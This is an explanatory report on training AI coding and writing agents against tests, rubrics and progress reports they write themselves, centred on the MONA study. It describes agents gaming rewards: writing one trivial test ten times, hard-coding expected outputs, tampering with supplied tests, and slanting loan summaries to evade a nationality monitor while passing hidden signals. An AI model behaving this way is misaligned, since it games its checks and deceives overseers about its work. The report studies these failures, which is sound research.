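# Rewards computed from tests, checklists and reports that the AI agent wrote itself

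## What does it mean for an agent to write the standard it is scored against?

Some methods for training AI systems score an agent against a standard that the agent wrote itself. A coding agent may write the tests that its code has to pass, and a writing assistant may write the checklist used to grade its answer. Developers do this mostly because other standards are scarce. Writing tests takes people time and money, and many open-ended tasks have no answer key. But the agent can then raise its score either by doing better work or by writing an easier standard.

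### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a program computes a number for the attempt, called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a situation, such as a programming problem, into an action, such as a program. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every text it could write next, and training shifts those probabilities.

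*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method in which the model writes sixteen programs for each problem. The algorithm takes each program's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes programs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all sixteen programs earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

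For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A set of tests is called a suite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example that returns 1 if every test passes within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Some designers instead use the pass rate, which is the fraction of tests that a program passes.

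### Two test suites for one sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The sorted-only suite has two tests, which check that [1, 2, 3] and [4, 7, 9] come back unchanged. The edge-case suite has three, which check that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3, 3], [2, −5, 0] becomes [−5, 0, 2], and an empty list stays empty. Here is how five programs do on each suite.

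| Program | Sorted-only suite | Edge-case suite |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | passes 2 of 2 | passes 3 of 3 |
| Returns the list unchanged | passes 2 of 2 | passes 1 of 3 |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | passes 2 of 2 | passes 2 of 3 |
| Sorts, but ignores minus signs when comparing | passes 2 of 2 | passes 2 of 3 |
| Sorts, but crashes on an empty list | passes 2 of 2 | passes 2 of 3 |

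Both suites are *valid*, meaning that correct work passes them. Only the edge-case suite is *discriminating*, meaning that wrong work fails it. A function that does nothing passes every test in the sorted-only suite.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a system for repairing bugs, measures the two properties separately, as the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail, and then averages them. On the five programs above, the sorted-only suite gets 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, and the edge-case suite gets 1 on both. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines a related measure, the detection rate, which is the probability that a suite exposes at least one error in a given wrong program.

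Measures like these need wrong programs, which mutation testing can generate. Richard Lipton proposed the method as a student in 1971. A tool makes one small change to a working program to produce a "mutant", then runs the test suite on it. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. *Ockhamareto* (2026) rewards a model that writes tests partly for the mutants those tests catch.

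The score depends on which mutants the tool makes, though. Flipping the comparison in the sorting function makes it sort in descending order, which even the sorted-only suite rejects. If all the mutants were that crude, the suite would get a high score. Other mutants are impossible to catch because they behave like the original. For example, a simple insertion sort that also swaps equal numbers still returns the right list.

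A suite can also be invalid. One that requires [3, 1, 3] to become [1, 3] would reject the correct sort and accept the program that drops repeats. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), suites written by language models accepted only 4 to 44% of correct solutions, and about seven in ten suites encoded a wrong expectation. As a remedy, the study ran each suite on a reference solution, one known to be correct, and discarded any suite that rejected it. *Veritas* (2026) reports the same weakness on 33 command-line tasks, where nearly all the agent systems wrote checks that rejected more than half of the reference solutions.

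### Why a pass only stands in for correct work

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls passing unit tests a proxy for working code. The Qwen Team at Alibaba makes a broader claim in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), that tests, rubrics and learned scoring models all approximate what a person wanted, which the person often cannot spell out until a counterexample turns up. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that a test-based reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. These conditions are strong forms of discrimination and validity.

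Test suites can accept wrong solutions even when the agent didn't write them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public collections of training tasks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then trained the same small model twice on 250 basic Python tasks, once with rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and once with rewards from a larger set of about 105 per task. In the run with few tests, 2,821 programs earned the reward but failed the larger set, and Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. After 400 training steps, the run with many tests was only 0.2 percentage points ahead on unseen tasks. This result is reassuring for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could not change its tests, but it is little evidence about a model that writes its own.

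Adding tests helps catch wrong solutions but can also cause correct ones to be rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the generated tests lowered the pass rate of solutions known to be correct.

Partial credit does not fix the proxy either. Li and colleagues found that rewarding the pass rate gave no reliable improvement over rewarding only a full pass. The share of test problems solved at the first try was 40.9% against 40.6% with one model, and 44.2% against 46.4% with another. They attributed this to a poor match between the pass rate and how close a program is to being correct. In the table above, for example, the do-nothing function earns a third of the edge-case marks because an empty list needs no sorting.

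### Four kinds of standard an agent can write

Tests are the obvious example of a standard that an agent can write for itself. Tao and colleagues describe how they go wrong without any cheating. An agent has to fix a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. It overlooks that condition, repairs the ordinary case, and writes a test for the ordinary case. The test passes but the bug remains, because the agent misread the problem in the same way when writing both the patch and the test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used self-written tests directly in a reward, training a model to write the tests first and then the code.

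An essay or a piece of advice has no expected output to compare it with, so developers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to score the answer. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained writes a rubric for the request and then the answer, and a separate model checks the answer against each criterion. The criteria range from explicit demands, such as a particular file format, to looser ones, such as concision. Yu and colleagues warn that a model could collect reward by writing a handful of trivial criteria. For a short guide to the sorting function, every guide would meet the criterion "is about sorting", while some would fail "explains what happens to duplicates". A criterion that every answer meets is useless for training, even if nobody meant it to be easy. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning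 with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calls such criteria saturated because they no longer separate better answers from worse ones.

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must guarantee. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, which no finite set of tests could check for a task like sorting. But if the specification is too weak, incorrect code can still pass. *SpecRL* (2026) includes a function that finds the largest number in a list, with the guarantee that the result is at least as large as every element. A function that returned the largest number plus one would also satisfy that guarantee. For a sorting function, "the output is in ascending order" is also too weak, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A full specification must add that the output contains the same numbers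 as the input, each the same number of times.

Finally, an agent can report on its own progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents on text-based household, science and web-shopping tasks. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward, a neutral one adds nothing, and a negative one subtracts 0.1. The reward also includes the environment's score for the finished task. This is the loosest of the four standards, because the agent earns the 0.1 just by writing a positive assessment, whereas code has to run against even a weak test.

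### Three questions that tell the designs apart

An agent can write the standard before or after it does the work. In *Think-with-Rubrics* the agent writes it first, so it can choose a standard that is easy to meet. In *EvoRubric* (2026) the policy writes eight answers to a request and then proposes new criteria for them, which are supplemented by a fixed set of base criteria. An agent that writes the standard afterwards can fit it to what it has already produced. Progress reports can also be written during the task or after it. Wang and Wu's agents judge themselves in the middle of the task. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent does this too, but it also rates every step again once the task is over and it knows whether it succeeded, and those later ratings shape the reward.

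*Can the author of the standard see the work?* This is separate from timing, because someone can write a test after the code exists without looking at the code. Software engineers call test writing white-box when the author can see the code and black-box when the author cannot. An author who sees the code may copy its mistakes into the test. For example, after studying the program that drops repeated numbers, the author may conclude that [1, 3] is the right answer for [3, 1, 3]. *ExecCritic* avoids this by giving the job to a separate test agent, which works from the bug report and the unrepaired code and never sees the patch. The system then freezes the tests so the repairing agent cannot change them. Both agents start from the same base model, and Tao and colleagues concede that they can still misread the bug report in the same way.

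*Code-A1* (2026) distinguishes between using machine-written tests as a reward in training and using them to choose among finished answers by keeping the one that passes the most tests. *ExecCritic* adds a third use, which is to tell the agent when to stop revising.

- As a training reward, the sorted-only suite gives all five programs the same score, so nothing pushes the model towards the correct one. The edge-case suite, counting only full passes, rewards the correct sort alone.
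- For selection, the sorted-only suite leaves a five-way tie and a one-in-five chance of picking the correct program. The edge-case suite picks it every time.
- As a stopping signal, the sorted-only suite tells an agent that began with the do-nothing function that it has finished. The edge-case suite sends it back to work.

A weak test suite does damage in all three roles, but only in the first, training, does it change the policy. A bad selection results in one wrong answer. If the same policy writes the tests and earns the reward, training can teach it to write weak tests habitually.

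### Altered standards and self-grading

Writing a weak standard is different from tampering with one that somebody else supplied. An agent tampers if, for example, it deletes the empty-list test from an edge-case suite that the project's owner provided. An agent given a specification could similarly weaken the promised result or exclude the difficult inputs. To guard against this, the system in Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) recovers the specification from the submitted program, compares it with the one it gave out, and lowers the reward for any change. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review of one model's training runs found interference with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the surrounding test machinery in 8.3%. Those attempts succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with the model's average of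 60%. An agent with enough access can even replace the test function itself.

We can expose tampering by comparing a standard with the original. When the agent wrote the standard itself, there is no original to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether the standard was any good.

In self-grading, the standard is fixed and comes from elsewhere, but the agent decides whether its own work meets it. An agent can leave the requirement "must handle empty lists" unchanged and still wrongly mark it as met after a glance at its sorting function. In its account of earlier research, *MetaRubric* (2026) groups systems in which the policy grades itself apart from those that train a rubric writer alongside the policy. Progress reports involve both writing the standard and self-grading, since the agent decides what counts as progress and then grades its own.

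Any of these can become *reward hacking*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as earning high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In ordinary speech the term suggests a deliberate trick, but the agent that forgot about empty lists made an honest mistake. The distinction matters less for training, because the algorithm works from the reward alone and an overlooked case earns the same reward as a deliberate omission.

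## Why does rewarding an agent for passing its own tests favour weak tests?

The argument rests on four premises, none of which involves an intention to cheat.

1. An episode has two steps. The policy writes tests and then writes code, and training increases the sum of the rewards for both.
2. The reward for the code is the share of the policy's own tests that it passes.
3. Some suites are easier to pass than others that earn just as much reward for the tests themselves.
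4. The policy writes one of these easier suites at least occasionally.

If all four conditions hold, episodes with easy suites get more total reward, and training makes such suites more common. Farquhar and colleagues built a training task with this pattern. A fixed language model marks each test on whether its input is legal and its expected output is right, but ignores how much of the problem the tests cover, so an easy suite can get full marks.

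### Adding up the rewards

Suppose the task is again to sort a list, and the policy's program fails on lists with negative numbers. The policy writes ten tests. In a strict suite, four of the ten lists contain negative numbers, and the program passes 60% of the tests. In an easy suite, none of the lists do, and the program passes every test. All the expected outputs in both suites are correct, so both suites score 1.0 for validity.

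| | Strict suite | Easy suite |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of tests the code passes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **2.0** |
| Share of broken programs the tests reject | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Total with this third reward** | **2.5** | **2.2** |

With the first two rewards, the easy suite earns 0.4 more than the strict one, although the program is identical and the validity check penalises neither suite. In a group of episodes split evenly between the two suites, the average reward is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the strict episodes −1 and the easy ones +1, so training moves the policy towards easy suites.

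Better code narrows the gap but cannot reverse it, since a perfect program would earn 2.0 with either suite. The incentive to write easy tests is therefore strongest on tasks where the policy codes badly, which is where good tests would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues also deduct 0.002 for every character of code, which can break the tie at 2.0 in favour of easy tests, because a function that returns its list unchanged is shorter than one that sorts it.

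The test-writing reward also has only a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The gap stays at 0.4 because both suites have the same validity score, but the low weight makes the validity check a weak deterrent against tests that are plainly wrong. A test with a legal input and a wrong expected output still gets 0.3 of a point. A suite containing only such tests would lose 0.07 in weighted reward, which is less than the code gains by passing one more test in ten.

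### Rewarding tests for the broken programs they reject

The third reward in the table puts the strict suite ahead, because most broken programs pass a suite without negative numbers. If the program passed only 30% of the strict suite, the two suites would tie. At 20%, the strict total would fall to 2.1 and the easy suite would be ahead again. The third reward also needs enough weight, because at half weight the strict suite earns 2.05 and the easy one 2.1.

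*Ockhamareto* gives a weight of 0.8 to the share of mutants rejected and 0.2 to validity. It leaves out coverage, the share of a program that the tests run, because a test can run every line and then check only that the function returned something. Its policy writes tests for code that somebody else supplied, so it earns no reward for code passing those tests, which would favour weak ones. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards each new test for rejecting mutants that no earlier test rejected, and penalises a test that rejects no new ones.

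*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) covers the harder case where one policy writes both a bug fix and a test. A fix counts as correct if it passes trusted tests that the policy never sees. Every episode with a correct fix gets a higher reward than any episode with an incorrect one, so a high score for its test cannot make up for a bad fix.

Even if a model writes only tests, rewarding it for valid tests can favour easy ones unless it is also rewarded for tests that reject wrong programs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewarding a test whenever all correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the result "permissiveness collapse".

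The best evidence comes from Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a problem description and write five tests, each an input with its expected output. With one version of the reward, which covered only format, validity and correctness, the share of fully correct tests rose from 28.59% to 47.04%. But the share of wrong programs that the chosen inputs could have exposed, if paired with the right expected outputs, fell from 24.06% to 21.60%. This share fell in all three training runs.

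Liang and colleagues tested whether the inputs had become easier by swapping them between models. The model trained without a detection reward gave the right output for 62.7% of its own inputs, but for only 59.6% of those chosen by a model trained with that reward. So part of its apparent accuracy came from choosing easier inputs.

This only partly supports the argument, because the validity-only model also became better at catching bugs. The share of wrong programs that its correct tests rejected rose from 12.23% to 14.36%, as the gain in correct outputs outweighed the loss in revealing inputs. Adding rewards for detection kept the inputs revealing, at 24.43%, but actual detection was slightly lower than the validity-only model's, at 13.67%. At this level of skill, wrong expected outputs reduced detection more than easy inputs did. This could change once a model gets most outputs right.

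### Three ways to end up with a bad standard

Rewarding an agent for passing its own tests gives it an incentive to choose easy ones. Its tests can also be weak without that incentive, because it fits them to code it has already written or misreads the task in the same way when it writes both the tests and the code.

An agent that writes the code first can easily fit its tests to that code. It can run the program and record the outputs as the correct answers, and every test will pass. A reward for passing encourages this, but models do something similar with no reward at stake. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked eleven language models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests required the buggy behaviour, compared with 0.46% when they saw the repaired code.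 Only 2.98% of tests caught the bug when the models saw the buggy code, compared with 8.51% when they saw the repaired code. These percentages are small because most tests concern behaviour that the bug does not affect.

More capable models may not be safer here. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-confirming tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues raised the share of bug-catching tests from 2.98% to 4.50% by hiding the code and giving the model only its own description of the method's purpose. Giving it the description alongside the code raised the share only to 3.17%.

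*Misreading the task*, as with the overlooked empty list in the previous section, happens without any incentive, and hiding the code does not prevent it. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated bug repair, describes the forms it takes in tests. Some tests never reach the faulty line. Others reach it without the condition that triggers the bug, such as a boundary value, and others trigger the bug but check so little that they still pass.

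*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written programs, even when the models had both a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

A weak test suite doesn't prove that the reward produced it. Stronger evidence would be that the tests get easier during training, but not in a comparison run with the same rewards and no link from the code's score to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran this comparison and found that difference.

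The routes also reinforce one another. A model that accidentally overlooks negative numbers writes an easy suite, earns 2.0 where a careful attempt would have earned 1.6, and becomes more likely to overlook them next time. The validity check does not correct this, because the tests the model did write are correct.

### When the incentive has no effect

Training can reinforce easy test suites only if the policy sometimes writes them. If it writes one in 1% of episodes, a group of sixteen episodes contains at least one about 15% of the time. That is often enough for training to favour them, because rare successes are strongly reinforced. If one easy suite earns a reward of 2.0 and fifteen strict ones earn 1.6 each, the easy episode gets an advantage of nearly +4 and each strict one about −0.26. Models often write weak tests without any incentive, so it would be surprising if a policy never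 produced one.

Weak tests are favoured only if the tests also get credit for the reward the code earns later. Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its own reward plus the later ones, often multiplying each later reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of writing a suite is then V + γP, where V is the validity score and P is the share of tests the code passes. With γ at 0.9, the strict suite is worth 1.54 and the easy one 1.9. Discounting shrinks the gap but removes it only at γ = 0, when both suites are worth 1.0. The group method from the previous section usually gives every word of an episode the same score, so the tests get full credit for the code that passed them.

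Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Their method, MONA, credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent then has an incentive to control only the current step, so when it writes tests, it gains nothing by making them easier for its later code to pass. It can still cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that looks up the expected answers in the tests it has been shown.

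Finally, the problem arises only if the agent's tests affect the reward for its code. In CURE, a system by Wang and colleagues, one model writes both code and tests, but only trusted tests supplied with each task determine the code's reward, so writing easy tests doesn't raise it. CURE's main training setting uses no reference solutions, but the trusted tests are still outside supervision, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out. Evidence that CURE works therefore doesn't show that a model can safely mark its code with its own tests.

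### The case for writing tests first

Writing tests is still useful. Programmers have long practised test-driven development, in which they write the tests before the code. This makes them decide early how the program should handle cases such as an empty list, which they would have to decide anyway. Liang and colleagues add that tests written before a program must express what it should do, since there is no behaviour to copy. Writing tests first therefore prevents an agent from fitting them to its code, but the agent can still choose easy tests.

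A stronger reply is that checking can be easier than solving. Wang and colleagues observe that a model can often write a demanding test without working out the whole algorithm. For example, a person can put six numbers in order by hand, including negatives and repeats, without knowing how to program a sort. If they are right, a policy that cannot yet solve a problem may still be able to write tests that catch its own mistakes. They also prove that, under a certain condition, many imperfect tests together identify the right program.

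Learning to write tests can also improve a model's code. Nunez and Najafirad trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write both code and tests, again using trusted tests to score the code. It solved an average of 35.94% of problems at the first attempt across five benchmarks, compared with 33.51% without the test-writing role. When they kept that role but rewarded a test merely for accepting all correct programs, the model solved only 33.91%. That 0.40-point gain over no test-writing may be chance, since two complete training runs of the full system differed by 0.61 points. The benefit seems to have come from learning to write tests that accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, which the reward has to encourage.

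The difference in difficulty between checking and solving also depends on the input. The correct output is easy to work out by hand for short, ordinary inputs, but can be hard to work out for the inputs that expose the most bugs. In Liang and colleagues' runs with both detection rewards, the model wrote 27 inputs that could each have exposed more than half of the wrong programs, and gave the right expected output for three of them. On inputs like these, a policy scored on its own tests risks losing reward twice, once for an invalid test when its expected output is wrong and again when its code fails the test.

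## What did a model learn when it wrote the tests first and the code second?

The model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then write a function that passed it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this in January 2025. Their experiment directly tests the argument of the previous section, because one model wrote both the tests and the code, and the code's reward depended only on those tests and the code's length.

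### The set-up

The problems came from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public collection of short exercises. Some of its tests were wrong, and some descriptions were so vague that expert programmers could not interpret them. The researchers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite the descriptions and produce new tests. Gemini then wrote twenty solutions to each problem, which the researchers grouped by the tests they passed. They kept a problem only if the largest group's share of the solutions was at least 50 percentage points above the second largest's. Gemini also invented new problems in the same style, which went through the same filter. The final set had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty hidden tests. A model therefore wrote the hidden tests too, and a misreading common to most of its twenty solutions could have passed the filter.

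The policy was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. It first read a problem and wrote ten tests. A fixed version of Flash judged whether each test was valid, ignoring coverage, and the suite's score was the average of these judgments. The policy then read the problem again, along with its own tests, and wrote the code. The code's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus the penalty for length.

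The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, their proposed remedy. The ten runs of each method differed only in the order of the problems and random variation.

### From narrow tests to a single test

Early in training, the tests were mostly correct but narrow, and the code had obvious mistakes. On a problem that required the smaller of two numbers, for example, the code returned the larger.

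After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent coded better, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested nine single words, such as "python" and "matplotlib", and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested a single letter, a blank space and several phrases, including "one two three". A program that treats the whole string as one word would pass every correct test in the ordinary agent's suite but not in the MONA agent's. Each suite has two wrong expected outputs, however, so both deserve the same score, 0.86, under the judge's marking scheme. Farquhar and colleagues think the narrower tests may have been an early sign of reward hacking, before the training curves showed any.

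By about 500 steps, when given the problem of sorting a list, the ordinary agent wrote a test that [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] comes back unchanged, repeated it ten times, and submitted a function that returns its input. Training had produced the do-nothing function described in the first section of this report. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sort.

Later the ordinary agent switched to a trick that works on almost any problem. It wrote ten copies of one test and a function that returns that test's expected output for any input. All ten tests were valid, so the judge gave them full marks, and the function passed every one.

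The ordinary agents ended with high rewards but low scores on the hidden tests, where the MONA agents did better despite earning less reward in training. A developer going by training reward alone would have picked the wrong agent. The paper shows these results as curves without final percentages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step* reward hacking, meaning that the high reward required at least two steps. A function that returns a constant fails a varied test suite, and writing ten copies of one test adds no reward until the code exploits them.

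### How MONA changes the objective

Both kinds of agent got the same rewards from the same judge. The only difference was whether training passed the code's reward back to the step that wrote the tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the one for the current step. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", leaves the later rewards out and favours the action that maximises

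rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step. The approval term, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimizes each step separately, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. In practice the researchers split each episode into one-step episodes and then trained as usual.

In the coding task, the judge's score for the tests served as the approval, since tests matter only because of the code that follows. The score was a crude forecast because it left out test coverage.

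For the two sorting suites in the previous section, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.6 for the strict suite and 2.0 for the easy one. MONA credits that step with 1.0 for either suite, so it doesn't push the model towards easy tests.

The proof of the general result uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that action. In the coding task, a chain runs from writing the tests, through the tests themselves, to the share of them that the code passes. MONA leaves this chain in place, since easy tests still make the code more likely to pass, but it no longer counts that share towards the reward for writing the tests.

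### Why the agent is indifferent to weak tests

MONA removes the incentive to write weak tests but adds none to write strong ones. If Flash had started out writing ten copies of one test for every problem, MONA would not have changed this habit as long as the test was correct. The code would have been worse too, because MONA still trains the coding step on the agent's own tests. The good result on the hidden tests therefore depended partly on Flash writing reasonably varied tests to begin with. The researchers confirmed that both kinds of agent tried strategies like repeating one test during training, so the result did not depend on the MONA agents never finding them.

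The MONA agent is indifferent only between test suites that the judge scores equally. In the capitalisation example, it made both of its mistakes on phrases of several words, whereas a single letter is hard to get wrong. A reward for validity therefore gives a model some reason to avoid difficult inputs, and Liang and colleagues measured that effect in the experiment in the previous section. MONA doesn't help with this, because the test-writing step earns the validity reward immediately.

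An overseer could supply the missing pressure by approving of tests that cover more of the problem. Approval worked this way in another of the paper's experiments, a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. The researchers took the approval from a policy that plays as intended, so blocking the camera received less approval. When they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

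### How far to trust the coding result

The researchers used an odd prompt in both steps, telling Flash that it was a bad programmer and that its task was to write an incorrect solution. They did this to leave room for improvement, because Flash had already had so much training on similar problems that more would not have helped.

This can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both used the same prompt. But it could have made careless tests and wrong programs more common at the start, which would give ordinary training more of them to reinforce. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the prompt subtly affects what the model tries. They also report that without the prompt, ordinary training still led to the hack, while MONA avoided the hack but taught the model nothing new.

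The model's starting habits matter. In early versions of the coding task, Flash had so little tendency to hack that both methods produced well-behaved agents. This fits the fourth premise of the previous section, that training can reinforce writing easy test suites only if the policy already writes them sometimes. The experiment shows that the incentive can come to dominate a model's behaviour, but not how often this would happen with other models and prompts.

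The length penalty was also large relative to the reward for passing the tests. At 0.002 points per character, a typical program lost between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and a loss of 1.0 cancels the whole reward for passing every test. A correct program of 300 characters would net 0.4, while a constant function of 50 characters that passes ten copies of one test would net 0.9. So even a perfect programmer would have had a reason to write easy tests. On the sorting problem the saving was tiny, since leaving out the call to the built-in sort removes eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Farquhar and colleagues say the penalty probably made the behaviour particularly strong there. A version of the experiment without the penalty would probably show a weaker effect in models that can already solve the problems.

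### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers in its tests. Some agents wrote such code as a long chain of if-statements, although the length penalty makes that a poor choice under the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones. That seems right for hard-coded answers, but the developer has to choose steps small enough to judge reliably.

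The agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. For instance, if the overseer read and believed comments, the agent could win approval for a test suite by adding a persuasive comment about its thoroughness.

The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. A step that looks good in the short run can also happen to set up a later hack, and MONA would then reinforce it by accident. The researchers think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

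The drawback of this protection is that the agent learns only from what the overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Similarly, a test that reminds the agent of an awkward case, and so helps it write better code, gets no credit for that help unless the judge foresees it.

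The coding experiment shows no such loss on the hidden tests, where MONA did better. MONA scored lower only on the training reward, which was misleading. If the training reward were accurate, a lower score would be a real loss. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to try closer monitoring first.

### How a frozen model brought the hacking back

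A program could try out a step to measure how useful it is, which may seem less wasteful than asking a judge to guess. Farquhar and colleagues tested this idea in a second two-step task, about loan applications.

In the first step, Flash summarises a loan application. In the second, it sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the loan, earning 1 for agreeing with the correct label and −1 otherwise. In the constructed data, cash flow predicts the correct label in 70% of cases and nationality predicts it in all of them, because every Welsh applicant is labelled "accept" and every English applicant "reject". An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any summary that mentions or hints at nationality.

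Ordinary training exceeded that ceiling and almost never triggered the monitor. The agent had learned to describe the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and unfavorably for an English one. In one pair of summaries, the applicant earns $61,468 and spends $61,113. The agent praised the Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about this task, Farquhar says that even a person reviewing the summaries has trouble noticing the slant without seeing them side by side. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

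The researchers then changed the source of MONA's approval. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model read it and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted, and because the frozen model was not being trained, the agent could not develop a code with its later self. But the agent learned to slant its summaries in ways that swayed the frozen model, so the hacking came back. Swapping the nationalities changed the decisions again.

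In a separate check that helps explain this, the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model throughout training and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early on, the agent had only a small advantage over the frozen model, so its slanted wording was already influencing a model that had not been trained to detect it. The agent later developed signals that it could read better than the frozen model could.

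The equivalent mistake in the coding task would be to have a frozen model attempt each problem and base a suite's approval on the share of its tests that the model passes. If that model coded as badly as the policy in the sorting example, the strict suite would earn an approval of 0.6 and the easy one 1.0, restoring the original gap of 0.4. The researchers tried the frozen model only on loans, but the same arithmetic applies to tests.

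A theorem in the MONA paper leads to the same conclusion. If the approval for each step equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the task's reward. In the coding task, the reward is flawed and the policy that maximizes it is the one that hacks, so MONA with this kind of approval would learn to hack.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank methods of approval by how much they depend on what actually happens next. In the safest method, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve of a step if it would help them. In a less restrictive method, overseers predict how useful the step will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does afterwards. The researchers expect this second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out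 the whole episode and copies the final reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid game and left out the coding and loan tasks. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. Heath confirmed these figures from result files that the original team released, not from a new training run. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the game, in which a program computes the best policy directly instead of training a neural network.

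In the new part of the work, Heath simulated an imperfect overseer by training one classifier to predict whether a move leads to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it leads to the hack. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent, whose approval came from a policy that solves the game perfectly.

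This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Heath also acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a repeat of the coding experiment. The prompts, the reward formulas and the method for building the problem set are public. However, the team released code only for the grid game, and says its procedure for training Flash includes proprietary details it cannot share. Another group could still run the same comparison on an open model, preferably one weak enough to write bad code without being told to.

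## What happens when the agent can replace the test function?

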